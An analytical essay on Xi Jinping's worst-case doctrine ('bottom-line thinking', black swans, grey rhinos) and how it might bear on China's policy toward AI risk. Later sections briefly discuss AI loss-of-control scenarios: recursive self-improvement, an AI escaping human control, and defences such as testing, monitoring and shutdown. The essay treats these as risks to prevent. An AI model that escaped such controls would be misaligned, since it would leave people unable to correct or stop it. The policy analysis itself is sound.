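# Bottom-line thinking and worst-case language in Xi Jinping's approach to AI risk

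## How China's leaders speak about risk, and what is at issue with AI

Xi Jinping, leader of the Chinese Communist Party since 2012, tells officials to practise bottom-line thinking (*dixian siwei*, 底线思维), which means planning for the worst case while working for the best result. He also tells them to prepare for "extreme scenarios" and to watch for "black swans" (rare, high-impact events that nobody foresaw) and "grey rhinos" (probable, visible dangers that people neglect). Xi has applied this language to the economy, technology, public health and foreign pressure, and officials across the country repeat it.

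At the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for keeping artificial intelligence "always under human control" and for measures "to forestall loss of control" (Xi, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系*, "Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance", 2026). He repeated the call for human control in November, at talks in Shenzhen that US President Donald Trump also attended, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

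If the instruction to plan from the worst case extends to an AI system that nobody can stop, Chinese officials have a standing reason to spend money and give up some growth to prevent that outcome. Otherwise, "human control" may commit them to very little. Xi's July speech does not settle the question. He spoke of "risk awareness" and of a safety "bottom line" (*dixian*, 底线), meaning a minimum that must not be breached, but he did not use the phrase "bottom-line thinking" or mention extreme scenarios, black swans or grey rhinos. Any link between worst-case planning and his language on AI therefore has to be argued from texts of very uneven quality.

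### Who speaks

Xi speaks in several roles. As General Secretary, he heads the Party, which directs the government, the army and the courts. As President, he addresses foreign audiences, as he did in Shanghai. He also chairs the Central National Security Commission, a Party body that coordinates security policy.

The Politburo, a group of about two dozen senior leaders below the General Secretary, regularly holds "collective study sessions", at which an expert lectures and Xi then gives instructions. Wen Gao, who directs a large AI laboratory and is a dean at Peking University, led one on AI. Gao was still the only scientist to have done so when Sheehan (2024) surveyed the field in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington.

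The Commission, whose work comes closest to planning for national catastrophe, is far more secretive. The Party's leaders decided to create it in November 2013. It first met in April 2014, and no other meeting was publicly reported until 2018. The Party does not publish its size, staffing or powers. It seems to meet about once a year, and often the only public sign of a meeting is a notice on a local Party website in which officials summarize the orders they have received. Its committees in provinces, cities and counties concentrate on domestic threats such as dissent and protest.

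### What outsiders can read, and how much it proves

After a closed meeting, outsiders usually get a readout, the official published summary. Xi's richest remarks on AI before 2026 came from Politburo study sessions, and outsiders saw only the readouts. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies makes this point in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum of specialists on the July speech.

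The July speech is a rare case in which a summary can be compared with the full text, because Xinhua, the state news agency, published both. Its summary, *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), came out early in the afternoon, nearly four hours before the full English version, Xi's *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026). The summary includes the sentence on human control but omits the sentence on loss of control and Xi's call for early warning and emergency response systems. State television's report, CCTV News' *习近平：确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下* (2026), uses the human-control sentence as its headline ("Ensure that AI always remains under human control") and also omits loss of control.

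If Xi had given the same speech behind closed doors, readers of the summary would not have known that he mentioned loss of control. A phrase's absence from a readout is therefore weak evidence of anything, though its presence is good evidence that the leadership wanted officials to see it. Arcesati calls the July speech Xi's first *known* mention of loss of control specific to AI, and Xi may well have raised it earlier in a closed meeting.

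A full text avoids the problem of omission, but speakers still choose their words for an audience. On 19 November 2026 Xi addressed the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum. The complete speech, *习近平在亚太经合组织第三十三次领导人非正式会议上的讲话（全文）* (Xi, 2026), presents AI only as a source of growth that economies should apply widely, and contains no warning about it. Yet Euronews reported Xi's appeal for human control from the same city on the same day. Readers could therefore conclude that Xi had dropped the subject of AI risk if they had only the forum speech, or overestimate how central it is if they had only the July speech.

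Audience also bears on sincerity. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in the DigiChina forum, reads the July speech as a real if subtle change of posture, and connects it to the progress of Chinese AI models: a country near the frontier that wants to lead on global rules has to engage with the worries other countries share. Lu leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic. A speech to foreign dignitaries cannot settle that. A closed-door instruction to Chinese officials would be better evidence of what the leadership wants done at home, and there outsiders are back to summaries. (*Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, sometimes prints fuller versions of Xi's internal speeches, often months later.)

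Formal Party decisions carry more weight than either, because officials have to act on them, but they are terse. In July 2024 the Central Committee, the larger body from which the Politburo is drawn, held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for years ahead. Its decision included a single clause calling for oversight of AI safety. Because the clause is so short, Sheehan looked at where the drafters had put it. It appears in a subsection on public security governance, after food and drug safety and the monitoring of biological hazards, in a passage that also covers disaster relief. Sheehan infers that the leadership had in mind large-scale threats to public safety, comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics. Concerns about what chatbots write appear in a separate section, so the clause is unlikely to be about censorship. Sheehan's reading is probably right,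 but it rests on the position of one clause.

Commentary covers some of what the leaders leave unsaid, but it has less authority. After the plenum, an official explainer listed AI's risks to employment, privacy and the norms of international relations. An opinion article in *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Central Committee, instead stressed the dangers of large general-purpose models and called for research into "frontier safety technology". Sheehan treats the two together as a mixed signal. Such articles show what the Party allows or encourages people to write and can show which way a debate is moving, but they are poor evidence of what the leadership has decided.

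Party writing on AI risk also reuses old statements. People's Daily's *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展* ("Protecting high-quality AI development with high-level security", June 2026) calls AI a "key variable" for national security, but its supporting quotation from Xi, on studying and preventing AI's potential risks, dates from 2018. Officials and Party writers are expected to repeat authorized wordings (*tifa*, 提法) exactly, so ten articles with the same sentence may amount to one piece of evidence.

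### The Comprehensive National Security Concept

Most of these texts share a framework, the Comprehensive National Security Concept, which Xi set out at the Commission's first meeting on 15 April 2014. It treats security as one system of many fields. Xi described the security of the people as its purpose, political security as its root and economic security as its pillar, with military and cultural security among its supports. Political security means the security of Communist Party rule and of the socialist system. The early list of fields ranged from military and economic security to ecological and nuclear security. It now has twenty entries, including artificial intelligence, food, data and the deep sea. In December 2020 Xi gave the Politburo ten requirements for applying the concept, including putting political security first and coordinating development with security. Xi set this order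 of priority before anyone in the leadership was publicly discussing AI that might escape control. An official who reports an "AI security risk" could mean a dangerous model, a data leak, dependence on American chips or a tool for spreading dissent.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) adds to the difficulty because it means both "safety", as in preventing accidents, and "security", as in protection against enemies. English-speaking AI researchers distinguish the two, usually using "AI safety" for the problem of systems that behave dangerously and "AI security" for the protection of systems from theft or attack. Chinese writers can show through context which they mean, but they don't have to. Sheehan writes "safety/security" where the context doesn't make clear which is meant.

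In the July speech, Xi called for 筑牢安全底线, literally "build firmly the *anquan* bottom line". The official English in the bilingual text is "strengthen the line of security", which suggests a defensive perimeter. A translator could just as faithfully have written "hold firmly to a safety bottom line", which an AI researcher would read as something close to a red line for dangerous systems. The official version also leaves out *dixian* ("bottom line"), so English readers cannot tell that Xi applied the vocabulary of bottom lines to AI.

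Translation can also make the leadership sound more cautious than it is. Later in the speech, Xi said that China gives equal weight to development and *anquan*. The official English presents *anquan* as a priority rather than one of two equal goals: China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development".

The ambiguity also appears in law. China's first AI regulations, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, require companies to carry out *anquan* evaluations. According to Sheehan, the evaluations were meant to stop content that was politically sensitive or that infringed people's economic and social rights. A foreign reader might mistake them for tests of dangerous capabilities.

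### What counts as catastrophic AI risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI will cause or enable harm on the scale of mass death, or a lasting loss of humanity's power over its own future. Prominent Chinese scientists have warned of it. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, co-wrote a 2023 paper with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio that warned of "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". Another co-author, Lan Xue, chaired the expert committee on AI governance at China's science ministry. AI scientists disagree about how likely such outcomes are and how soon they could happen, and some policy specialists consider the subject a distraction from the harm AI already causes.

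A catastrophe could result from misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to do harm and the system does what they want. A small group with little training might, for example, get expert guidance from AI on making a biological weapon, or use it to find and exploit flaws in a power grid's software. Most defences against misuse limit who can use a powerful model, make it refuse certain requests, or monitor for suspicious use.

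Loss of control (*shikong*, 失控) is a situation in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, and it can happen without a malicious user. Wen Gao, the scientist who lectured the Politburo, and co-authors described one way it could happen in a 2021 paper that Sheehan summarizes. An AI with broad, human-like abilities learns to improve its own design, and each improvement makes it better at further improvements, until it far exceeds human intelligence. They conclude that without sufficient countermeasures, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Defences against loss of control focus on the system itself, such as testing its behaviour before release, monitoring it afterwards and keeping a reliable way to shut it down. A government with firm control over its companies and internet users could therefore be well prepared for misuse but have no defence against loss of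 control.

In his July speech, Xi used separate terms for the two dangers, 滥用恶用 ("abuses and malicious use") and 失控 (*shikong*, "loss of control"). The second term may reflect concern about AI itself escaping human control, but officials also use this everyday word when technology or events in general get out of hand. Xi used it in January 2026 at a Politburo study session on future technologies as a whole. "Controllable" (可控) is even less specific. Arcesati, in the DigiChina forum, lists political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology among its possible meanings, and doubts that the speech shows concern about AI systems with goals of their own.

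### Two readings of the worst-case language

Xi's worst-case language may mean that a sufficiently severe danger deserves costly preparation even if it is unlikely. If so, the doctrine would cover AI escaping human control as soon as the leadership believed this was possible, even if it had never happened.

Leaders may instead use this language as a formula for mobilizing officials to be vigilant and act fast on existing priorities. If so, their using it about AI would show that AI had become a priority, but would reveal little about how they weigh an unlikely disaster against what they would have to give up to prevent it.

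## Bottom-line thinking: its origin and what it tells officials to do

The better reading depends partly on what Xi is instructing officials to do. The idea predates him, and he has explained it in more than one way, some much more demanding than others.

### Mao, Deng and the early Xi

When the Communist Party held its Seventh Congress in the spring of 1945, Japan was close to defeat and a civil war with Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists looked likely. Mao Zedong gave the concluding report on 31 May. According to China Youth Daily (2021), he told the delegates that a secretary on Chiang's staff had read Mao's proposal for a coalition government and found only the two characters for "civil war" in it. Mao then listed seventeen difficulties the Party should prepare for, including the loss of large base areas, the destruction of tens of thousands of its troops, natural disasters, the assassination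 of its leaders, disagreement at the top and, as the seventeenth, anything else unexpected.

In *论毛泽东对底线思维的探索与思考* (2022) ("On Mao Zedong's exploration of bottom-line thinking"), Kong Cuiping, a philosopher at Nanjing University, applies the later term "bottom-line thinking" to Mao's writings. In one passage Kong quotes, Mao wants the Party to foresee the "most difficult, most dangerous and darkest" possibilities and to work towards victory from there. Kong also reports Mao's view that preparing too late is worse than preparing too early. This argument compares the harm from two mistakes, so it would hold even for a danger that had never occurred. But Mao was just as critical of comrades who exaggerated dangers and then did nothing. Kong writes as an admirer and interprets Mao through Xi's vocabulary, so the article is better evidence of how the Party now wants people to read Mao than of an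 unbroken doctrine since 1945.

Deng Xiaoping, who led China's market reforms, put the idea in more managerial terms. In 1988, with difficult price reforms ahead, he advised officials to plan for the possibility of larger risks and have countermeasures ready. He said the sky would not fall if a big risk then came. Preparing in this way was a means for reformers to keep taking risks.

Xi was already expressing the idea of bottom-line thinking about two weeks after he took office. On 30 November 2012, in remarks on slow world growth and surplus industrial capacity, he advised thinking "from the bad side", preparing as fully as possible and striving for a fairly good result. He was using the term itself by 10 December 2013, when he told the Party's annual conference on the economy to "adhere to bottom-line thinking", to prepare for the bad in everything and to strive for the best result (凡事要从坏处准备，努力争取最好结果).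 His reason was that a country climbing from middle to high income faces more risks, and more complex ones, than a country climbing out of poverty. Both remarks appear in a volume of Xi's statements on risk that a Party research institute compiled in August 2020. The volume is a selection, so an earlier use may well exist.

Xi's wording has varied. He spoke of preparing for "the bad" in 2012 and 2013, but by July 2017 he was telling officials to start from "the worst". An official who prepares for a bad year does much less than one who prepares for a collapse. English versions hide this difference. *百个双语词汇98底线思维* (2021), an entry in a bilingual glossary of political terms from Xi'an International Studies University, has the milder Chinese formula but translates the term as "Preparing for Worst-Case Scenarios". Its Chinese definition does mention the worst case, describing a person who calculates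 the risks, estimates the worst that could happen and accepts it. Xi and those who explain him seem to use "bad" and "worst" interchangeably, so it is unwise to read much into either word.

Xi twice explained in 2018 what he meant by bottom-line thinking. On 5 January he began with a familiar idea from management writing, that a barrel with one short stave cannot be filled. He added that a barrel with a hole in its base holds no water at all, and that guarding against major risks is like reinforcing the base. He said officials should control every kind of risk but concentrate on those that affect the whole system and could delay or interrupt China's "great rejuvenation", the Party's programme for making the country strong and prosperous. Xi called this the "fundamental meaning" of bottom-line thinking. On 29 June he gave a different explanation, saying he had stressed the term so often to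 remind the Party of an old maxim about not forgetting danger in times of safety, ruin in times of survival or chaos in times of order. Huanqiu, a Chinese state-run news site, included the June explanation in a chronology of Xi's remarks on risk.

Xi's January explanation ranks risks by how much damage they could do, and a planner could use it to decide where to spend money. His June explanation only describes a state of mind officials should have. These two explanations, given within six months of each other, each support a different reading of his worst-case language.

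### The speech of 21 January 2019

A year later Xi made bottom-line thinking the theme of a seminar for the country's most senior officials. The main public record is Xinhua's readout, which the Washington think tank CSIS provides in Chinese and English as *Improve Prevention and Control Capabilities, Focus on Preventing and Resolving Major Risks*. The seminar opened at the Central Party School in Beijing, where the Party trains its leading officials. Premier Li Keqiang presided. The whole Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership group, attended, along with the heads of the provinces, the ministries and the main military bodies.

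Xi began by calling the situation "generally good". He then set out the major risks in seven fields, told officials to watch for black swans and grey rhinos, and assigned them tasks in each field.

| Field | What Xi told officials to do |
|---|---|
| Politics | Carry out the leadership's requirements on political security |
| Ideology | Strengthen official opinion, tighten governance of the internet, improve the political education of the young |
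| Economy | Steady the housing market, help small firms to borrow, wind up "zombie" companies, protect jobs, trade and investment |
| Science and technology | Reorganize research, remove duplication, build an early-warning system, speed up legislation |
| Society | Improve employment, schooling, health care and food safety; fight organized crime; settle disputes locally |
| External environment | Protect Chinese projects and staff abroad, stop one risk from setting off another |
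| Party building | Continue the fight against corruption, guard against slackness, incompetence and distance from the public |

Much of this is ordinary government work. The economic instructions are the most detailed, and their aim is modest and doesn't depend on a theory of catastrophe. Xu (2019) reported in *Readiness to manage risks called key task*, an article for the state newspaper China Daily, that local authorities were to stabilize employment, finance, trade, investment and expectations so that the economy would perform "within a reasonable range".

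Xi also gave officials duties that applied to every field. Preventing major risks was their "political responsibility", and each had to guard against risks in their own area. They were to anticipate how events would develop and what hidden dangers they carried. They also had to set up mechanisms for analysing risks, assessing the risks of a decision, coordinating the response and assigning responsibility, which could change how an office makes decisions. Xi asked for a "fighting spirit" as well, though an official could meet that demand just by giving a speech, and he wanted younger officials sent into real struggles to acquire it.

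Although the seminar was named after bottom-line thinking, the readout mentions the term only twice outside the title, once among the opening exhortations and once in a list of six kinds of thinking that officials should improve, alongside strategic, historical, dialectical, innovative and rule-of-law thinking. Lower-level officials had to work from this readout, which does not define the term.

AI comes at the end of the passage on science and technology. Most of the passage is about China's capacity to innovate, including scattered research teams, national laboratories, and the advantages of developing technology independently. Xi then called for faster work on a system to monitor threats to "S&T security" and warn of them early, and for faster legislation on "artificial intelligence, gene editing, medical diagnostics, autonomous driving, unmanned aerial vehicles, and service robots". In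 the Chinese sentence, this list applies to the legislation, while the early-warning system covers technology in general. CSIS's English translation could be read as applying the list to both.

AI was therefore part of the doctrine from its main public statement, more than seven years before Xi spoke of AI and loss of control in Shanghai. It was one of six technologies listed under one of seven fields. The six, which include service robots and medical diagnostics, look more like new products that lacked laws than a list of the gravest dangers. Xi had gone further less than three months earlier, when he told a Politburo study session on AI to set up monitoring and early warning for AI safety in particular. The 2019 readout includes none of that detail and does not describe what a disaster involving AI would be.

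The instruction then passed down the hierarchy. In April 2019 the Party propaganda department at Shanghai Jiao Tong University issued a study packet on the speech for the Party groups that run the university's schools and departments. It set four topics: the state of the country, where the major risks lay, what leading officials should do about them, and in what spirit they should do it. The speech answers all four, so a group could easily study bottom-line thinking without practising it, because nothing in the packet required the group to ask what the worst thing was that could happen in its own laboratories. One university's packet is weak evidence about the whole system.

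### What the method consists of

Xi came closest to describing a procedure on 14 December 2016, at another annual conference on the economy. He said policy-makers should "fully estimate the worst possibility", work to prevent it, and hold the bottom lines in finance, living standards and the environment. Once they had the worst scenario clearly in mind, he added, they could press on through difficulties and turn danger into opportunity, and the sky would not fall, an image Deng had used before him. The Xi'an glossary's version of the formula adds a final phrase about keeping a firm hold on the initiative.

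Together, these remarks mean that an official should identify the worst case, set the minimum to be held, prepare for trouble, and then keep the initiative and pursue the original goal. Xi's remarks on finance show how each step can work in practice.

For the worst case, Xi listed eight kinds of risk that were building up in 2016, including bad loans, shadow banking, a property bubble and government debt. He said that if China ran into big trouble in future, finance was a likely place for it, and he recalled that the American subprime crisis had broken out overnight. In October 2015 he had set the minimum, which was to avoid a systemic financial crisis. To prepare, officials were to spot, report and handle problems early and bring down debt. In July 2017 he warned that it would be too late once something had gone wrong, and that officials would have to put up with market swings and bad publicity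 while they cleaned up the sector. He had also said in December 2014 that if a systemic crisis threatened, the authorities should go beyond routine measures and step in decisively, with methods he compared to surgery. The goal throughout was a financial system that served the rest of the economy.

These pieces come from four speeches over nearly three years, and Xi never presented them as one plan. Still, they show that the doctrine can produce something a ministry could act on. The 2019 passage on technology includes some preparation (early warning and new laws) but neither a worst case nor a minimum. In finance, Xi could also point to a real crash in another country, while nobody can point to a real case of an AI system escaping human control.

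### Caution and ambition

The last step, pursuing the goal, matters as much as the other three. A person who has already considered the worst case has less reason to turn back when things get difficult. In 2019 Xi told officials to fight a well-prepared battle against risk, but also to take the "strategic initiative" and turn crisis into opportunity. Xin Ming, a leading Party theorist, drew a similar lesson in *Study Times*, the Central Party School's newspaper. According to a summary by CCAS, an Indian research centre that follows Chinese politics, Xin wanted policies made "for the worst possibilities" and insisted that officials stay on course when this became difficult. He wrote that the risks would cause unease and pain but were "not terrible".

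Bottom-line thinking does not tell officials to choose the policy with the least bad worst outcome, a rule that decision theorists call maximin. In an April 2016 speech on cybersecurity, Xi said that there is no absolute security, and that a country that pursues it regardless of cost will carry a heavy burden and may neglect other dangers.

What bottom-line thinking tells officials to do about a new technology depends largely on which outcome they consider worst. In September 2013 Xi told the Politburo that the coming technological revolution was among the uncertainties hardest to control, and he went on to warn about missing it. China would then be like an athlete who stayed in the old stadium after the competition had moved to a new one, he said, so it must not wait, watch or slacken. The method's four steps are a reason to build faster if the worst case is falling behind the United States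 in AI, but a reason to test more and perhaps to wait if it is a system that nobody can stop. To choose between these worst cases, officials have only the standard Xi gave in January 2018, which is how much each would harm national rejuvenation.

### Limits, red lines and awareness of hardship

Three terms are easy to confuse with bottom-line thinking. The closest is "bottom line" itself, a minimum that officials can hold to without any view about what would happen if they failed. Alongside its advice about the worst possibilities, Xin's article lists five bottom lines: no challenge to Party rule, no systemic financial risk, control of key technologies, no breach of environmental red lines, and no sacrifice of core national interests. These specify what officials should protect, but not how it might be lost or what to do then.

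A "red line" (红线) in diplomacy is a warning to another government, as when Beijing tells Washington that Taiwan is one. It works only if the other government hears it and expects a response to crossing it. Bottom-line thinking doesn't require other governments to know about it, and a government may prefer to keep its worst-case plans secret. At home, Chinese officials use "red line" more loosely to mean a prohibition. In 2015 and 2016 Xi applied the term to workplace safety, saying that lives must not be sacrificed for economic growth. "Bottom line" can also be used this way. In November 2019, during the protests in Hong Kong, Xi accused violent protesters of challenging the "bottom line" of the principle under which Beijing governs the city, where a diplomat might have said "red line".

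"Awareness of hardship" (*youhuan yishi*, 忧患意识), which CSIS translates as "awareness of danger", is an attitude. In June 2014 Xi defined the Communist version as worry for the Party, the country and the people, and called it a responsibility. He often mentions it together with bottom-line thinking. In a speech of 11 January 2021, quoted by Hunan Daily (2021), he said officials must "strengthen" awareness of hardship and "adhere to" bottom-line thinking to be ready for harder conditions. The attitude gives officials a motive to use bottom-line thinking as a method, but a worried official may still have no plan. In June 2018 Xi explained bottom-line thinking in terms of not forgetting danger, which comes close to reducing it to this attitude.

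A government can keep to a limit without planning for the worst case. Suppose it sets a minimum rate of growth and approves more borrowing and construction whenever the economy slows towards that rate. It respects its bottom line every year, but nobody has asked what will happen when extra borrowing stops working, and the debt may be making a banking crisis more likely. China had some experience of this. Xi said in July 2017 that the country's total debt had reached 247% of GDP by the end of 2016, 104 percentage points more than in 2008. Defending growth does not account for all of that, and Xi mentioned China's high savings rate and stage of development. But he had also acknowledged that China added to its already excessive industrial capacity to withstand the global financial crisis.

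On the distinction drawn here, such a policy keeps to a limit and involves no bottom-line thinking. Xi himself uses the term more loosely. In the December 2013 speech, he treated keeping growth above its floor as bottom-line thinking. But the same passage also included at least the start of a plan for what might go wrong below that floor. He accepted that growth would slow, named local debt, property and shadow banking as dangers, and called for measures to keep local trouble from spreading to the whole country.

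In October 2015 Xi said that China should try to prevent major risks from materializing, or else be able to withstand them and come through. A limit serves only the first aim, so one test of whether officials are practising bottom-line thinking is what they have prepared in case the limit fails. Rules against dangerous systems would satisfy Xi's July 2026 call for a safety bottom line in AI, but bottom-line thinking would also require a plan for a system that broke those rules and that nobody could switch off. The closest he came to asking for such a plan was his call, in the same speech, for early warning and emergency response.

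## Black swans and grey rhinos in Chinese official language

Officials can plan better for the failure of a bottom line if they know whether the danger is foreseeable. In Xi's vocabulary, the terms "black swan" and "grey rhino" come closest to making this distinction. He took both from books published in the United States, and the meaning of "black swan" changed much more than that of "grey rhino" when the Party adopted them.

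### What Taleb and Wucker meant

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader and a professor at New York University, defined a black swan in *The Black Swan* (2007) as an event with three features. People do not expect it, because nothing in their experience points convincingly to it. Its effects are extreme. Afterwards, people make up explanations that make it look predictable. Black swans need not be disasters, and Taleb's examples include the rise of the internet. Whether an event is a black swan also depends on the observer. When a farmer feeds a turkey daily for a thousand days, each meal makes the turkey more confident of the next. Its slaughter is a black swan for the turkey but not for the butcher.

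Taleb thought it futile to forecast black swans and advised people to become robust to them instead, by keeping reserves, avoiding heavy debt and never staking everything on one outcome. On this view, the managers of a ruined bank are at fault for borrowing so much that a shock could ruin it, not for failing to predict the shock.

Michele Wucker, an American policy analyst, described nearly the opposite of a black swan in *The Gray Rhino* (2016). A grey rhino is a highly probable danger with a large impact that people can see but still neglect. They deny it, put off dealing with it or argue over the remedy, often until they panic. Those who had the warning and the power to act are therefore responsible, and they cannot claim that nobody could have known.

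### From the newspapers to Xi's speeches

State journalists brought the term "grey rhino" into Chinese politics. In March 2017 a Xinhua reporter, writing about the backlash against globalization, argued that grey rhinos were more frightening than black swans. Du (2017), writing in a Xinhua newspaper that July, recalled the reporter's example of inequality, which had been growing for a long time without getting enough attention and, after the financial crisis, helped set off a series of black swan events.

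The term became politically important that summer. On 14 and 15 July the leadership held the National Financial Work Conference, which sets financial policy for several years. On 17 July *People's Daily* ran a front-page commentary that warned of both black swans and grey rhinos, and Goldkorn (2017), in *China to tame 'gray rhinos'*, credited the newspaper with making the term popular in Chinese business. The commentators' main point, that preventing systemic financial risk was the fundamental task of financial work, came from Xi's speech to the conference. They may have added the animals themselves, since the long excerpts from the speech in the Party's 2020 volume of Xi's statements on risk include the main point but neither animal. Investors took the commentary as a sign of a coming crackdown and sold shares in small companies.

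Xinhua's *Watch out for 'grey rhino' in jungle of financial risks* (2017) credited Wucker with the term and identified China's own rhino as the financial risk that had built up through debt-fuelled investment. According to *Identifying 'gray rhinos' key to reducing their risk* (2017), an article from SAIF, a finance school in Shanghai, the office that serves the Party's top economic policy body listed five possible sources: shadow banking, the property bubble, the debts of state-owned companies, local government debt and illegal fundraising.

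In December three economists at the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Luo, Liang and Yang (2017), used both terms to analyse how a crisis might start. They considered China's total debt the largest grey rhino, and a violent shock from abroad the black swan. An economic slowdown or a rise in interest rates could turn the debt into a crisis, but the greatest danger was that a foreign shock would do so through trade. Their reasoning is fairly close to Taleb's. A heavily indebted country would suffer more from a shock whether or not anyone predicted it, so paying down debt also protects against shocks that nobody has thought of.

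Xi used both terms on 5 January 2018, in a speech to new members of the Central Committee and the heads of provinces and ministries. He told them to be "highly vigilant" (高度警惕) about black swans and to "guard against" (防范) grey rhinos. Xinhua's readout of the speech includes the rest of the sentence but omits both terms.

Black swans and grey rhinos both appeared in the public readout of the January 2019 seminar on bottom-line thinking. An English summary, the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Chinese President Xi Cautions Heightened Vigilance in Party Speech*, keeps Xi's distinction between staying alert for black swans and taking steps to prevent grey rhinos. By then the terms covered far more than finance, and foreign analysts differed over what Xi was worried about. The Foundation connected the warning partly to the economy, which had grown by 6.6% in 2018, its slowest rate in 28 years.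 The Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Jinping Warns Against the "Black Swans" and "Gray Rhinos"* interpreted it as a warning about a "color revolution", a popular uprising of the kind that brought down several governments in former Soviet countries. Officials could look up which rhinos the leadership meant in 2017, but by 2019 they could no longer tell from the phrase alone which danger to deal with.

### How surprise became a failing

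Luo and colleagues report that the government's slogan in 2017 was to guard against (防) both black swans and grey rhinos. Xi's version is more careful because it uses two verbs, and a person can be vigilant without claiming to predict anything. But in the sentence just before it, he said that anticipating where risks lie is the precondition for guarding against them.

In April 2018, Xi used "black swan" in a sense even further from Taleb's. Speaking about the Yangtze river region, he warned that officials who mishandled the closure of outdated industry there could "trigger" both black swan and grey rhino events. An event that officials can cause by mishandling a known problem is hardly one without warning signs, so "black swan" here means little more than a sudden bad outcome.

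Chinese explanations of the term also loosened it. Luo and colleagues define a black swan as an improbable event that is *hard* to predict and does great harm, so a more capable official might have predicted it. Du defines it even more loosely, as an event with a small probability and a huge impact, and doesn't mention whether anyone foresaw it.

In September 2019 Xi told leading officials that they should be able to tell from rustling grass that a deer had passed, and from wind in the pines that a tiger was coming. They should know where hidden risks lay, what form these would take and how they would develop. Taleb, by contrast, argues that the events that matter most come without such signs, or with none that anyone can pick out in advance. Since preventing major risks was also a political responsibility, an official could not easily claim that an event was unforeseeable.

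In May 2015, Xi spoke of holding people responsible for neglect of duty that led to serious public safety incidents. He did not say that officials would be punished for missing a black swan, but a surprise is easy to mistake for neglect in hindsight, as Taleb's third feature implies. A leader who has listed enough dangers can also treat most surprises as something his subordinates should have been ready for. In February 2020, as COVID-19 spread, Xi reminded officials that his January 2018 speech had listed sixteen specific risks, including a major infectious disease like SARS. He added that some officials' abilities had clearly fallen short.

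Some of Xi's instructions are closer to Taleb's advice. In December 2015, a few months after a chemical warehouse exploded in the port of Tianjin, he told the Politburo Standing Committee that it was unacceptable to keep failing to think of things, and that the safety margin sometimes had to be higher. He was blaming people for a lack of foresight, but also asking for protection that works even when foresight fails. During the floods of July 2020, he said it was better to prepare and not need the preparations than to need them and not have them. Both remarks concern familiar kinds of disaster, and engineers and flood managers already know how to build the safety margin he wanted.

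### Ding Xuexiang at Davos

On 21 January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and member of the Politburo Standing Committee, applied the grey rhino metaphor to AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos. In his prepared address, *Keeping to the Right Path of Multilateralism* (Ding, 2025), he presented AI as a source of growth that poorer countries should share and did not mention grey rhinos. He used the metaphor afterwards, when answering a question from Klaus Schwab, the Forum's founder.

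The fullest official account in English is the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025). Ding called AI governance a challenge for the whole world. If countries descended into "disorderly competition", he said, it "would turn into a 'gray rhino' right in front of us". In the version on the website Geopolitechs, uncontrolled competition would make grey rhino risks "imminent", and according to China Daily (2025) it could lead to a grey rhino "scenario". All three paraphrase a spoken answer, and it is unclear from them whether Ding meant that the competition was itself the grey rhino or that it would bring one closer.

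Ding also does not describe the harm in any of them, but he recommended the United Nations' experience with nuclear safety and biosecurity as a model, which suggests he had large-scale harm in mind. He compared developing AI to driving on an expressway, where a driver who doubts the brakes will not feel safe pressing the accelerator. The comparison treats safety as a condition for faster development, as does much of Xi's language on risk.

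Wucker uses the term to blame people who could act and have not. Ding did not use it to blame his own government. He said that China already had robust regulation and would not engage in excessive international competition, and that all countries should write the rules together, with the UN at the centre. Du had used the metaphor in much the same way in 2017, when he named climate change and refugees among the world's grey rhinos and wrote that countries could deal with them only by acting together. Officials had to deal with particular grey rhinos within China, but Ding and Du treated international ones as a responsibility shared by all countries.

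Xi does not seem to have called AI either a black swan or a grey rhino. Neither term appears in his July 2026 speech in Shanghai or in the published excerpts from the October 2018 Politburo session on AI, where he quoted Stephen Hawking's remark that powerful AI could be the best or the worst thing for humanity. He used both terms at the January 2019 seminar, but mentioned AI in a separate passage. He may have applied one of the terms to AI elsewhere, but on this evidence, the claim that he regards runaway AI as a black swan is an inference.

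### Where loss of control fits

By Taleb's definition, AI escaping human control can no longer be a black swan for China's government. In 2021, Wen Gao and his co-authors described a way it could happen, and Xi has called for measures to prevent it. A particular escape could still be a black swan, because nobody knows which system might escape or how.

If so, forecasting would be of limited use, and so would the early-warning system that Xi called for in July 2026, since its designers can only look for signs that somebody has thought of. The government would do better to make sure that power grids, banks and hospitals can run without AI, and to limit how much any one system controls. These measures would help even against failures nobody has described, but they work only if people survive the first failure and can repair the damage. If an AI system took control permanently, nobody would be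 in a position to repair anything, so a government that takes this possibility seriously also has to try to prevent it.

Loss of control would count as a grey rhino only if it were both probable and neglected. Xi gave some evidence of neglect at the 2018 session, when he said that China's research on AI safety was relatively weak and its policies lagged behind. Probability is harder to establish because AI scientists disagree about it. If officials accepted that the danger was probable, they would have little reason to wait for better forecasts. They would need to put someone in charge and accept immediate drawbacks, such as delaying a system's release until it passed its tests, much as Xi had asked financial regulators to accept market swings. Officials who think the danger improbable can reject the label and the reason to act that comes with it.

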